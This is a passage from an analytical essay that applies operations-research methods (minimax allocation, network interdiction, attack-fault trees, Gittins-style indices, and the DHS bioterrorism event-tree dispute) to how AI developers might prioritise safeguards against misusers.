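so a rise of 0.01 in either route's success raises it by 0.005. An equilibrium weight is thus the derivative of the minimax risk with respect to a route's success, just as Birnbaum's measure is the derivative of the fixed-share risk. The value of λ, also ½ here, is how much the worst case falls for each extra unit of budget.

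Now suppose that hardening route B is only half as effective, as it might well be for a model that people run on their own machines. Levelling A and B requires

(0.30 − θ) + (0.20 − θ) / 0.5 = 0.15,

which gives θ = 0.183. The misuser must make aᵢvᵢ equal on the two routes, or the defender would shift money from one to the other, so B needs twice the weight of A. The weights are 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B. Route B now outranks route A, although the minimax plan still spends 0.117 on A and only 0.033 on B.

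This is consistent because an equilibrium weight, like Birnbaum's measure, gives the value of a given fall in a route's success without regard to the cost of achieving it. The value of another unit of spending is aᵢvᵢ, which is 1/3 for both routes. This value must be equal for every route that receives money in a minimax plan, so once a developer has levelled its routes, it cannot use any ranking to decide which of them to fund next.

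The weights also depend on the size of the budget. If hardening B is half as effective as hardening A, and C is as easy to harden as A, the weights change as follows.

| Budget | Worst case | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.10 | 0.30 to 0.20 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.20 to 0.10 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0.40 to 0.80 | 0.10 to 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Route B has no weight until the developer has spent 0.10, because under the gap rule any improvement there gives no benefit before that point. Immediately afterwards, it has twice the weight of A. Two developers with identical models and misusers could therefore publish opposite rankings of A and B, and both be right, if one had a larger budget. The Birnbaum measures, in contrast, would be 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at every budget.

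When ranks change as the budget grows, a developer with a single resource does not have to undo earlier work, because Golany and colleagues prove that the minimax spending on each site never needs to fall. The result can fail with two resources. In their counterexample, two sites have potential damage of 2 and 1. The defender has one unit of a first resource, which can lower the damage by 1 at the first site or by 0.6 at the second, and the minimax plan uses it at the first. The defender then gets two units of a second resource, each of which lowers the damage by 0.8 at the first site or by 0.2 at the second. If the first resource stays where it is, the worst case can fall only to 0.68. If the defender moves it to the second site and uses all of the second resource at the first, the worst case falls to 0.4. A developer that hires more engineers might similarly find that its specialist reviewers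 are now in the wrong place. Golany and colleagues suggest that a defender with a choice might do better to expand the resource that is more costly to move, because having more of one resource never requires the defender to remove that resource from a site.

### If some misusers never switch

Minimax spends money to stop misusers who know the success rate of every route, but few people who try to misuse an AI model will know this. Shan and Zhuang's mixed model, in which the attacker is strategic with probability q and otherwise follows fixed probabilities, gives the share of such misusers above which minimax is the better plan. In the three-route example, the fixed-share plan has an expected risk of 0.20q + 0.155(1 − q), and the minimax plan has 0.175q + 0.1675(1 − q), so the minimax plan is better when q is above one third. Because the model is linear, no compromise between the two plans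 beats both at any value of q.

Shan and Zhuang studied how to divide the $675 million that the United States government distributed among 47 urban areas in 2004, using estimates of each area's expected property loss from terrorism. New York accounted for more than half of the total expected loss but received 7 per cent of the money. In one of their cases, $1 million of protection lowers an attack's chance of success by about 1 per cent. If the terrorist is strategic with probability 0.8, the best plan in that case gives New York $298 million and reduces the expected loss in each of the top six areas to $20.9 million. It gives no money to Boston, which ranks seventh with an expected loss of $18 million.

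Against a terrorist who is equally likely to attack New York or Chicago whatever the defences, the best plan spends everything on those two cities and lowers the loss in each to $7.5 million. San Francisco is then unprotected, at $57 million. A government that chooses the levelled plan expects to lose $20.9 million from either kind of terrorist. The other plan loses $7.5 million if the terrorist is not strategic and $57 million if he is. The two are equal when

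57q + 7.5(1 − q) = 20.9,

or q = 0.27. This agrees with the threshold that Shan and Zhuang report for the case. They prefer the game-theoretic plan as long as the chance of a non-strategic terrorist is below 0.73, and that is the lowest threshold among the twelve cases they compare at this budget. When they vary the budget from nothing to $2 billion, the threshold stays above 0.58, though they acknowledge that it can drop below one half in extreme cases.

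These results favour minimax partly because the non-strategic terrorists in this comparison concentrate on the most valuable cities, which a levelled plan protects anyway. The three-route example favours minimax less if all the misusers who never switch work without AI, on route C. A defender who planned only for these misusers would spend 0.10 to close C and could use the remaining 0.05 to lower A to 0.25. The minimax plan, which spends nothing on C, would then be better only if more than 57 per cent of misusers were strategic. Shan and Zhuang mention a related criticism, that game theory often hedges too little because it protects only against the few most harmful attacks.

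An analyst who cannot estimate q at all might use info-gap analysis, a method for making decisions without probabilities. *Allocating Security Expenditures under Knightian Uncertainty* (Ben-Gad, Ben-Haim and Peled, 2019) applies it to dividing public money between competing defence measures. The analyst sets a standard for the outcome and looks for the plan that would still meet it with the largest errors in the estimates. Suppose the standard is a risk of at most 0.18. The minimax plan meets it whatever the shares are. If C keeps its 10 per cent of misusers, the fixed-share plan meets it only while route B has no more than 70 per cent. If the standard is 0.16, the minimax plan fails even with the present shares, while the fixed-share plan succeeds until B's share passes 30 per cent. The fixed-share plan, though less cautious, can therefore be the more robust one when the standard is demanding.

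Defence sometimes achieves little. *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience* (Bier and Gutfraind, 2019) defines a system's defensibility as the fraction of its value that a given defensive effort saves. Its first example has ten urban areas with $719 million at risk. If nothing is protected, an attacker who picks the best target destroys $413 million in New York. If the defender protects New York, the attacker moves to Chicago and destroys $115 million. Averaged over protecting one to ten areas, defensibility is 53 per cent against this attacker and less than 9 per cent against one who strikes at random. Defence saves more against the strategic attacker here because that attacker would do much more damage if nothing were protected.

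When the targets have similar values, the order reverses, and defence achieves less against a strategic attacker than against a random one. Bier and Gutfraind made up a second list of ten assets whose values decline slowly from 719 to 413, for which average defensibility is 2.5 per cent against the strategic attacker and 5.9 per cent against the random one. Protecting the most valuable asset only sends the strategic attacker to one worth 712, so it saves 7 out of a total of 6,308. Where defensibility is low, they recommend other strategies, such as deterrence or effective emergency response. A misuser who can choose among several AI models of similar ability would be in much the same position as the strategic attacker with the second list.

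### Unlisted routes and unknown aims

Minimax requires a list of the misuser's options, and omitting one can do more damage to the plan than getting a probability wrong. Suppose there is a fourth route, D, with a 0.25 chance of success, that the developer has not thought of. The minimax plan lowers A and B to 0.175, but the worst case is really 0.25. Against a misuser who knows about D, all of the spending on B and more than half of the spending on A achieves nothing. If the developer had known about D, it could have spent 0.10 on A and 0.05 on D and brought the worst case down to 0.20. The fixed-share plan also has a worst case of 0.25, but it was not designed to limit the worst case.

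The chances of success on the listed routes may be wrong too, because they depend on how hard the misuser tries. Zhuang and Bier (2007) observe that most earlier models gave the attacker only a few discrete options, such as whether to attack, and argue that defending efficiently also requires predicting the attacker's effort. The linear model does not include effort, so if hardening route A made some misusers work harder at it, each unit of spending there would achieve less than aᵢ implies.

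Minimax can limit harm without knowledge of the misuser's aims, because the defender measures each route by the harm it would do and the plan caps that harm at θ on every listed route. But a defender who ignores those aims may miss a better plan. Bier and Gutfraind give an example in which the defender can protect only one of three assets, worth 10, 5 and 1 to the defender and 1, 10 and 5 to the attacker. Under minimax, the defender protects the first, so the attacker chooses the second and the defender loses 5. If the defender protects the second instead, the attacker chooses the third and the defender loses only 1. But if the attacker actually values the assets as the defender does, the defender loses 10 by protecting the second.

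The airport example shows the same problem with more realistic data. The defender measures damage by the number of departures and protects O'Hare in Chicago first. The attacker prefers airports in populous cities and would have chosen Los Angeles anyway, so the first round of protection achieves nothing. Average defensibility is about 5 per cent, compared with 11 per cent when both sides rank the airports the same way.

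A defender who has some idea of the attacker's aims can plan for a range of them. Wang and Bier (2011) model an attacker with several goals and use a probability distribution to represent the defender's uncertainty about how much weight the attacker puts on each. Wang and Bier (2012), in *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences*, estimate those weights from experts' partial rankings, which are easier to obtain than numerical estimates. This approach lies between fixed shares and minimax, because the attacker still responds to the defences but the defender plans around the likely responses instead of only the worst one.

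Bier finds that when the defender does not know the attacker's preferences, the best plan sometimes leaves a location undefended to steer the attacker, even though this can look negligent. In a related paper, Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson find that the defender prefers to allocate resources centrally. Separate owners, each protecting only their own location, would have no reason to care where the attacker went next.

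AI developers are mostly in the position of those separate owners. A developer that controls only the hosted model can lower the worst case to 0.20 by spending 0.10 of its 0.15, but spending the rest on that model lowers it no further. In the original example, where route B is as easy to harden as route A, the developer could lower the worst case to 0.175 by spending 0.125 on its own model and giving the other 0.025 to whoever could harden route B.

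## Why the most important set may not come from a ranked list

Levelling comes close to giving a defender a ranked list, since a defender with one resource never has to take money back from a route. But that result assumes that routes are separate and that spending can be divided as finely as necessary. Routes often share steps, and many defences are all-or-nothing, such as an identity check that a developer either has or lacks. Operations researchers have worked on such problems since the 1950s, mostly for railways, pipelines and power grids.

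### Worst-case attacks on a railway

In 1955 T. E. Harris and F. S. Ross of the RAND Corporation estimated how much military cargo the Soviet railways could carry towards Europe. *Assessing and Improving Operational Resilience of Critical Infrastructures and Other Systems* (Alderson, Brown and Carlyle, 2014) uses the same network to teach attacker-defender optimisation. An attacker can destroy k sections of track, and the railway's operator then reroutes the cargo as well as the remaining track allows. The attacker anticipates this rerouting and chooses the k sections that leave the operator with the least capacity.

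The roles are reversed for an AI developer, who is in the attacker's position and chooses which routes to close, while the misuser is in the operator's position and looks for another route. The k sections whose loss disrupts the railway most correspond to the k steps a developer would most want to block.

In symbols, let y_e be the cargo on section e and F the total that arrives. Let x_e be 1 if the attacker destroys section e and 0 otherwise. The attacker solves

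min over x, max over y: F − 2·Σ x_e·y_e, with Σ x_e ≤ k.

The operator cannot exceed the capacity of any section, and each station must send on whatever it receives. The second term is a computational device that keeps the operator from using destroyed track, since a ton sent over such track would add one to F and subtract two.

The operator's half of the problem has a classic answer. A cut is a set of links that every path from the start to the destination must cross, and the greatest possible flow equals the capacity of the smallest cut. The attacker should therefore pick one cut and destroy its largest links, which leaves a flow of

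min over cuts C: (capacity of C − capacity of the k largest links in C).

The best cut to work on can change with k, so the best set of links can change too. The table gives the solution for the Soviet network. Each pair of numbers stands for the stations at the ends of a section.

| Sections destroyed | Flow left (thousand tons) | Worst set of sections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 163 | |
| 1 | 127 | 35–40 |
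| 2 | 97 | the same, with 34–39 |
| 3 | 73 | the same, with 37–45 |
| 4 | 49 | the same, with 36–41 |
| 5 | 32 | the same, with 35–39 |
| 6 | 15 | 22–35, 23–35, 24–36, 26–38, 34–35, 34–39 |
| 7 | 0 | the five-section set, with 35–41 and 38–46 |

Up to five attacks, each set contains the one before it, but the six-section set keeps only one member of the five-section set, 34–39. This network is still a mild case, because an attacker who followed a fixed list (the five sections, then 35–41 and 38–46) would do as much damage as possible after every number of attacks except six.

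Simulating random failures is a poor substitute for solving for the worst set. Alderson, Brown and Carlyle compare the worst-case sets with 10,000 random sets of each size. When only a few sections fail, the random sets include some of the worst ones. For seven sections there are more than ten billion possible sets, and none of the random ones comes close to stopping the traffic. An analyst who estimated the value of AI safeguards by switching them off at random could miss the worst combinations in the same way.

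### The most vital link in a small network

The usual rules of thumb can fail even when the defender has to choose only one link. One example is a network with seven nodes and nine links that carries goods from node 1 to node 7. Goods reach node 3 either directly or through node 2, a detour that can carry only 5 units. They then go to node 5 directly or through node 4, and each of these routes can carry 10 units. From node 5 they go to node 7 directly or through node 6, and either route can carry the whole flow. The maximum flow is 20 units.

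| Rule of thumb | Link chosen | Flow left without it |
|---|---|---|
| Largest capacity | 5–7 | 20 |
| Largest flow in the usual solution | 5–6 or 6–7 | 20 |
| Largest link in a smallest cut | 3–4, 3–5 or 4–5 | 10 |
| Comparing the flow with and without each link | 1–3 | 5 |

Link 1–3 is the most vital link even though it is in neither of the network's smallest cuts. The correct test is the least a link can carry in any solution that achieves the greatest flow. Link 1–3 must carry at least 15 units, because the detour can take only 5. Link 5–7 carries 20 units in some of these solutions and none in others. A large flow on a link is weak evidence of its importance if the traffic could easily go another way.

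A ranking of routes by their share of misusers works like the largest-flow rule, and it has the same weakness when misusers can switch.

The two problems differ because a railway can use all its routes at once, while a misuser with one attempt uses only the best. Alderson, Brown and Carlyle describe how to handle cases like the misuser's. A route's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, so its negative logarithm is a sum over the steps, which can serve as the route's length. The route most likely to succeed is then the shortest path, and hardening a step lengthens every route that uses it.

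The same thing happens in models of real places. In *Operational Models of Infrastructure Resilience*, Alderson, Brown and Carlyle (2015) describe a model of road traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area, which they checked against rush-hour traffic, including when the Bay Bridge was closed. In the model, blocking a small section of Interstate 880 for a day can disrupt commuting more than closing any one of the seven major bridges for the same time. Someone who ranked the area's roads by how well known they are would probably start with the bridges.

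### Sets that share no members

The rail network's best sets overlap for most numbers of attacks, but another network's might not. Suppose goods must pass through four stages in turn, each with five parallel links whose capacities total 25.

| Stage | Capacities of its links | One lost | Two lost | Three lost | Four lost | Five lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 9, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
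| X | 8, 8, 3, 3, 3 | 17 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Y | 7, 7, 7, 2, 2 | 18 | 11 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Z | 6, 6, 6, 6, 1 | 19 | 13 | 7 | 1 | 0 |

Each entry is the flow left after an attacker destroys a stage's largest links. With one attack, the best choice is to destroy the link of capacity 9 in stage W, which leaves a flow of 16. With two, it is to destroy the two links of capacity 8 in stage X, which leaves 9. With three, the best targets are the links of capacity 7, and with four, the links of capacity 6. These sets share no links, so the most important pair does not include the most important single link.

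An attacker who uses a ranked list anyway does only slightly worse, relative to the original flow, than one who picks the best set. The list that takes stage X's links from largest to smallest leaves 17, 9, 6, 3 and 0 units after one to five attacks, compared with the best possible 16, 9, 4, 1 and 0, so it is never more than 2 units worse out of an original 25. The same construction works with n links in each stage and n − 1 stages, and when n is large, a list taken from the middle stage is never worse than the best set by more than about one sixteenth of the original flow. The error can still be large relative to the flow that remains. After four attacks, the list leaves three times as much flow as the best set. That would matter to a defender trying to bring the risk of a very serious harm close to zero, even if a railway planner might not care about 2 units in 25.

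In practice too, the worst-case targets for a larger attack may not include all those for a smaller one. The 2014 tutorial includes results for a real but unnamed power grid, where one attacker can bring down an overhead line and a substation takes two to four. As the number of attackers rises from one to twelve, components enter the worst-case target list and drop out again. One substation is on six of the twelve lists, mostly those for few attackers, and another is on seven, including all the lists for larger groups. Alderson and colleagues suggest counting such appearances as an informal measure of importance. This is a reasonable summary, but the count depends on which numbers of attackers the analyst includes.

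### Choosing defences for an unknown number of attacks

The method extends to protecting the network by adding one more decision at the start. The defender chooses which links to protect, the attacker then destroys the worst set of unprotected links, and the operator reroutes:

max over w, min over x, max over y: F − losses on destroyed, unprotected links,

where w is the defender's choice. On the Soviet railway, protecting one section gives little extra flow for most numbers of attacks, but it raises the number needed to stop all traffic from seven to eight. Protecting two raises it to ten. With six protected, four attacks leave just over 80,000 tons, compared with about 50,000 with none protected, and after ten attacks the railway still has about a fifth of its capacity.

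The 2015 paper gives a smaller example in which two depots supply fuel to 14 places that each need one barrel. Moving a barrel along one link costs $1, and each place that gets no fuel costs the operator $10. With no damage, the operator's total cost is $25.

| Links lost | Worst set | Cost | Cost with one link protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10–13 | $33 | $32 |
| 2 | 2–7, 9–13 | $62 | $50 |
| 3 | 2–7, 10–13, 11–15 | $87 | $80 |
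| 4 | 2–7, 8–12, 10–11, 10–13 | $113 | $82 |
| 5 | 6–10, 7–8, 8–12, 10–11, 10–13 | $131 | $104 |

The worst single link to lose, 10–13, is not in the worst pair, but it is in every larger worst set. Protecting the best single link saves $1 if the attacker can destroy one link and $31 if the attacker can destroy four. Alderson and colleagues conclude that a component usually has no single value, and that analysts should value sets of components instead.

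A ranked list sometimes works here too. If the attacker can destroy exactly three links, the best defences follow an order of priority, with link 10–13 first and 7–8 next. This order no longer holds when the number of attacks varies, and it fails more badly when the defender can also build new links. Protecting an existing link takes one unit of the defence budget and building a new one takes two. With four units, the best defence against two attacks is to build two links, but against five attacks it is to protect four existing links.

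For a defender who has two units to spend and does not know how many attacks to expect, the paper compares three plans. One protects links 2–7 and 10–13, and the others each build a single new link. The paper recommends building link 5–10, which gives the lowest cost for every number of attacks except two, where it is a close second. If the defender needs a list because the work will be done in stages, the paper suggests choosing the best single defence first, then the best addition to it. This gives a usable order, but the later choices are best only given the earlier ones.

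### Pairs of safeguards in the three-route example

Suppose that a misuser has three possible routes and takes the best one available. The defender's three possible measures are to block route A, to block route B, and to have sellers check buyers of the controlled material that every route needs. The checks lower the success of all three routes by 40 per cent.

| Measures taken | Misuser's best chance | Gain |
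|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | |
| Material checks | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Block A | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Block B | 0.30 | 0 |
| Material checks and block A | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Material checks and block B | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Block A and block B | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| All three | 0.06 | 0.24 |

Material checks are the best single measure, but the best pair is blocking A and blocking B, even though blocking B has no value on its own. Choosing the two measures with the highest separate values would leave the misuser with a 0.12 chance of success, compared with 0.10 for the best pair. By the gap rule, blocking B becomes useful only after A is blocked. Material checks remove a fixed proportion of whatever chance remains, so they reduce it by less once other measures have lowered it. If the checks halved the chance of success on every route, the two pairs would tie at 0.10.

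The fixed-probability tree has the same problem. With the original shares, blocking A alone reduces the risk by 0.21, the checks alone by 0.104 and blocking B alone by 0.04. Combining the top two, blocking A and the checks, leaves a risk of 0.03, while blocking both A and B leaves 0.01. Here, though, the best pair does include the best single measure, blocking A.

Ranking measures by their average contribution can also pick the wrong set. Alderson and colleagues mention the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, as the kind of quantity they would like. It averages what a member adds over every order in which the group could form. In the example, blocking A scores 0.117, material checks 0.087 and blocking B 0.037. These scores add up to the full gain of 0.24, so they share out credit fairly, but the top two are again blocking A and material checks, which is the wrong pair. Any score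 that gives each measure one number can fail in this way, because the value of a pair depends on how its members interact.

### Misusers who watch for failures

So far the misuser has chosen a route once the defences were in place and kept to it, but a misuser may also learn something during the attempt. An attack-fault tree, which combines accidental failures and deliberate attacks in one diagram, can represent this. For example, a thief robbing a bank needs a disabled alarm and an open vault, and either could result from an attack or an accident.

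Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2024), in *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes*, considers a system that shuts down if either of its two components is disabled. A component is disabled only if it fails by accident, with probability 0.5, and the attacker spends 10 on attacking it. An attacker who must act before seeing any failures succeeds with probability 0.5 by spending 10 on one component, or 0.75 by spending 20 on both. An attacker who sees the failures first only needs to attack one failed component, and so succeeds with probability 0.75 while spending at most 10, and 7.5 on average.

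The value of a defence also depends on what the attacker can see. Suppose the defender makes one component immune to failure, and the attacker has a budget of 10. An attacker who sees nothing picks the other component and still succeeds with probability 0.5, so the improvement doesn't help. If the attacker can watch for failures, the improvement lowers their chance of success from 0.75 to 0.5. Even in a system with two components, a ranking is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the attacker can observe.

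### The attacker's own ranking

Attackers can also change route after each success or failure. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (Tan, Chin and Ling, 2026) models this for computer security. The attacker tries to reach a target through a network of controls, such as passwords and firewalls. Each attempt on control e takes time ℓ_e, and its chance of success never rises as failures accumulate. After a set number of failures, the control locks the attacker out. The attacker can switch at any time to another control within reach. Reaching the target at time T is worth e^(−λT), so delay lowers the reward, and an attacker who never reaches it gets nothing. The factor e^(−λT) can also represent the chance of having escaped detection until time T, which may suit a misuser whose account the developer is monitoring.

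The defender has a fixed total delay to divide among the controls and solves

min over ℓ, max over π: E[e^(−λT)], with Σ ℓ_e = 1,

where π is the attacker's plan, including what to do after every possible success or failure. The number of such plans grows exponentially with the size of the network, and a standard solver failed to finish within 15 minutes on any of the test networks. Tan and colleagues show that the attacker needs only a number for each available control, called its index, and that the best plan is always to attempt the control with the highest one.

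The index comes from imagining an offer. Suppose that the attacker can stop at any time and collect a fixed sum γ. If a control is the last before the target, an attempt succeeds with probability p, and β = e^(−λℓ) is the discount for the time it takes, then making one attempt and stopping if it fails is worth

β(p + (1 − p)γ).

The index is the offer at which the attacker is indifferent between trying and stopping, which is

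γ = βp / (1 − β(1 − p)).

For a control with others behind it, the index is this fraction multiplied by the value of everything the control opens up, calculated with the offer still available. The index does not depend on how many times the attacker has failed at the other controls.

The proof covers series-parallel networks, whose parts are placed one after another or side by side as alternatives. While the attacker works on one alternative, the others stay as they were, and once one succeeds, the rest no longer matter. Ling and four co-authors had already solved the case in which every route is a separate chain of controls, in a 2026 paper at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference. They used the index that John Gittins introduced in 1979 for problems like choosing among slot machines. According to Tan and colleagues, that paper also found that a defender who plans against an attacker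 who follows a simple rule of thumb can end up with a very poor allocation.

An example with 20 branches shows why separate chains are not enough. With λ = 1, an attack on control A always succeeds but takes 2.5 units of time, so it is worth e^(−2.5) = 0.0821. An attack on control B also always succeeds and takes 1 unit. Behind B are 20 more controls, and getting past any one of them leads to the target. Each allows a single attempt, which takes 0.1 units and succeeds one time in ten.

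One success against B opens all 20 branches, but an attacker who models them as separate chains thinks each needs its own attack on B. In that model, one chain is worth 0.033 and an unlimited number would be worth only 0.048, so the attacker chooses A and gets 0.0821. Attacking B first, trying the branches in turn and falling back on A if they all fail is worth 0.1769, more than twice as much. With these numbers, B is the better start once there are at least three branches.

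It is just as hard to capture the defender's view of this network in a ranking. Removing any one of the 20 branches lowers the attacker's value by about 0.0006, so all 20 would be near the bottom of a list, and their scores would add up to about 0.011. Removing all 20 together lowers the value by 0.095, more than eight times that sum. Removing B alone has the same effect, because every branch depends on it.

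The attacker thus has an exact ranking of the controls, while the defender has none. But a control's index depends on how long it takes to attack and on what lies behind it, so any change the defender makes also changes the attacker's ranking. Hardening the control with the highest current index is therefore a rule of thumb that is not guaranteed to produce the best allocation.

The results are mathematical, and Tan and colleagues did not test whether human attackers behave this way. Their experiments measured computing time. On networks of up to 600 controls, their method found every index in under 15 seconds. Two of the five types of network came from published models, one of an attack on a password-protected file and the other of an attempt to gain administrator rights. These had only 11 and 12 controls.

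The method can handle steps that the attacker must complete in a fixed order, such as getting past a model's refusals and then avoiding account monitoring. But if the attacker must complete several steps and can choose their order, as when a misuser needs information, money and materials, finding the best plan becomes weakly NP-hard. No known method solves all such problems quickly as they grow, although cases with suitably small whole-number inputs may still be manageable. Ordinary AND-gates in a fault tree set no order, so the result does not apply to many risk models.

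A developer with a short list of possible safeguards may be able to find the best set by checking every combination. In an example from Alderson, Brown and Carlyle's tutorial, choosing which three of the Bay Area's seven bridges to protect against an attack on two takes 735 runs of a traffic model this way. Twelve possible safeguards give only 220 sets of three. But evaluating each set requires a model of what misusers would do once those safeguards were in place, and such a model is much harder to obtain for misusers than for commuters.

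## Risk models compared in the dispute over terrorism event trees

An event tree needs a probability for every branch, even where the branch is somebody's decision. For its first assessment of bioterrorism risk, in 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) asked experts to supply those probabilities. Two years later a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, recommended against using the assessment for decisions until the department corrected it. The argument that followed lasted several years and was about whether an analyst can treat an opponent's decision as a chance event. The fixed-probability tree does this by assigning 70 per cent of misusers to route A.

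### How the department ranked the threats

A 2004 presidential directive called for regular assessments of biological threats, and officials told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that they wanted the threats grouped in order of risk. DHS took its method from nuclear safety. *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2008 report, describes an event tree with 17 stages, from how often a group would attack to whether anyone would detect the attack. Five were opportunities to detect or stop the terrorists. The other twelve were the terrorists' own decisions, such as which target to attack and which of 28 biological agents to use.

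Experts gave each branch an expected probability and a range around it. A computer program drew a probability from each range, multiplied the probabilities along each path through the tree, and combined the results with estimates of the deaths at the end of each path. It did this 500 times for each agent. DHS then divided every figure by the total, so that the 28 means added up to one, and reported the mean and the 5th and 95th percentiles for each agent.

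The committee thought the ranges pointless, because they had no effect on the overall forecast. Suppose that branch i leads to a distribution of deaths fᵢ(x), and that an expert is unsure of the branch's probability ξᵢ. The overall distribution is

f(x) = Σ E(ξᵢ) · fᵢ(x),

which depends only on the mean of each ξᵢ. An expert who thinks a probability is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.4 therefore produces the same forecast as one who says 0.3. So a wide range can't stand in for the terrorists' reactions to a new defence. It averages out to one fixed number.

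Dividing by the total caused a different problem. The scaled figures gave each agent's share of the risk, as the Fussell-Vesely measure does for each route in the three-route example. The committee imagined cheap detectors, public education and quarantine that together cut the expected deaths from every agent to a third. The scaled figures would not change, just as halving the success of all three routes leaves their Fussell-Vesely values unchanged. DHS (2008), replying to a draft of the committee's report, said that the White House officials who used the assessment wanted relative risk, and that analysts could easily undo the scaling. That is fair, but an official who sees only relative risk cannot tell how much a defence against every agent would reduce the total risk.

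### What the committee wanted instead

The committee complained mainly about the twelve decisions. It wrote that the probability of an adversary choosing a course of action should be "an output of analysis, not an input". In the department's tree, the experts' probabilities did not depend on the estimates of deaths. If researchers discovered that an agent was far deadlier than anyone had thought, the expected deaths would rise, but the probability that terrorists would choose that agent would stay the same. The probabilities also stayed fixed over time, although terrorists could watch the country's defences and adjust.

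The stage for repeated attacks had a similar flaw. If a group evades capture after each attack with probability λ, and nothing else changes, the expected number of attacks is 1/(1 − λ), or 10 when λ is 0.9. The committee found that the assessment's formula gave 1.25 and a later correction gave 91. It also said even the right formula would be misleading, because a first attack would change the country's defences and analysts would have to estimate every probability in the tree again. DHS acknowledged only one of the mathematical errors the committee alleged, and said it had not affected the results.

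In another chapter of the National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment and Adding Risk Management*, the committee offers three replacements. The simplest keeps the department's tree but turns each of the terrorists' decisions into a decision node. The model works back from the end of the tree and picks the branch with the greatest expected damage at each of these nodes. In the three-route example, this would replace the shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 with 1, 0 and 0. If the developer blocked route A, the shares would become 0, 1 and 0, and no one would have to estimate them again.

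Another replacement came from operations researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School, including Gerald Brown, who also worked on the railway model. It has the same sequence of a defence, an attack and a response:

min over d, max over a, min over m: D(d, a) − M(d, a, m),

where d is the set of defences, a is the attack, D is the expected damage, and M is the damage that a response m prevents. The remaining replacement is a game between the two sides in which the damage from each attack is random. The committee acknowledged that none of the three might be a complete solution. The game model had no means of choosing a package of defences, for instance, and nobody knew how long it would take to solve at a realistic size.

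All three models assume that the attacker wants the outcomes the defender fears, and the committee cited a captured al-Qaeda training manual to support this. If the terrorists have some other aim, the defender does better than the model predicts, so the estimate is cautious. The committee was also recommending work by some of its own members. Brown was a member, and Gregory Parnell, the chairman, had been presenting the decision-tree model at conferences. DHS pointed this out in its reply, but the members' involvement doesn't affect whether the models are right.

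### The defence of event trees

DHS denied that it had ignored the terrorists' intelligence. It said the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had first discussed the terrorists' aims and reasoning, so the numbers already reflected them. It also objected that the committee's models assumed too much, because an attacker who always chooses the most damaging option must know how much damage each option would cause. The US government could not always predict that itself, even after a decade of modelling. An analyst would need to know what the terrorists believed about the consequences, and DHS thought no such data existed.

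This is a strong objection to using the worst case as a forecast, but a weaker defence of the tree. An analyst who has thought carefully about the terrorists' reasoning still writes down one number for each branch, and that number reflects the defences in place at the time. DHS also reported that a simpler analysis, run in parallel, confirmed 75 to 80 per cent of the ranking, but two analyses by the same department can agree because they share an error.

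The fullest argument for event trees came from Barry Ezell of the US Army and Detlof von Winterfeldt of the University of Southern California, in a note that DHS (2008) attached to its reply. They argue that analysts find it hard to estimate the probability of a complex event directly, and that an event tree breaks the event into parts that are easier to judge. Relative judgements are easier still. Many people who could not say how likely a radiological attack was over ten years would agree that it was more likely than a nuclear one, because it would be less difficult. Insurance modellers divide up terrorist attacks similarly. Ezell and von Winterfeldt published a longer paper with three colleagues, *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, in 2010.

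Ezell and von Winterfeldt accept that the probability of an attack depends on what the defender does. They propose estimating probabilities conditional on present defences and motives. They argue that all probabilities, including those of a flood or a pump failure, are conditional on what the analyst knows. Analysts have to reassess the probabilities when the defender adds a new defence. For example, Ezell and von Winterfeldt expected that equipping airliners with countermeasures against portable missiles would deter terrorists from planning such attacks at all.

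The argument works for describing present risk. In the three-route example, 0.26 is the correct risk today however misusers might react to a change tomorrow. But an importance measure changes one probability and keeps the others at the baseline, so an analyst who uses it to assess a new defence has left out the reassessment that Ezell and von Winterfeldt's own rule requires. That reassessment would take a great deal of work. The committee counted at least 5,448 distinct probabilities for each agent in the department's tree, and a defender with ten possible defences could choose among 1,023 combinations, each of which might lead terrorists to choose differently.

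Ezell and von Winterfeldt also polled seven experts on risk and decisions. Five agreed that event trees were useful for terrorism. The other two, Vicki Bier and Yacov Haimes, had reservations about using probabilistic methods alone. The experts did not necessarily know the department's assessment, and nearly everyone in the dispute would have agreed that event trees had some use. In its 2007 interim report, the National Academies committee had written only that event trees were not developed to model intelligent adversaries. Its final report recommended exploring other models "in addition to using event trees". The sharpest disagreement was over whether the government should use the 2006 results in the meantime.

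### What the attacker can find out

Brown and Cox disputed the 2010 paper's claim that conditioning works the same way for terrorists as for machinery. Several of their examples concern an attacker who learns the defender's estimates. In one, the attacker avoids the top and bottom of the defender's ranking and attempts the attack in the middle, so the ranking is self-defeating. In another, a less confident attacker might trust the ranking and attempt the attack it rates most likely to succeed. The ranking would then be self-fulfilling, and a randomly generated one would be as accurate as one from experts. The same expert ranking could be accurate or inaccurate, depending on how the attacker uses it. Both examples require the attacker to see the ranking, though, and the department's results were secret.

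Another example requires no leak. The usual formula in terrorism analysis is

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence,

where the threat is the probability of an attack and the vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds if it occurs. Brown and Cox consider an attacker who waits until the chance of success that day is at least p. Suppose that the chance varies evenly between 0 and 1 from day to day. An attacker with p = 0.5 waits two days on average and succeeds 75 per cent of the time. One with p = 0.9 waits ten days and succeeds 95 per cent of the time. The defences are the same in both cases, so an expert who gives a figure for vulnerability is also guessing how patient the attacker is.

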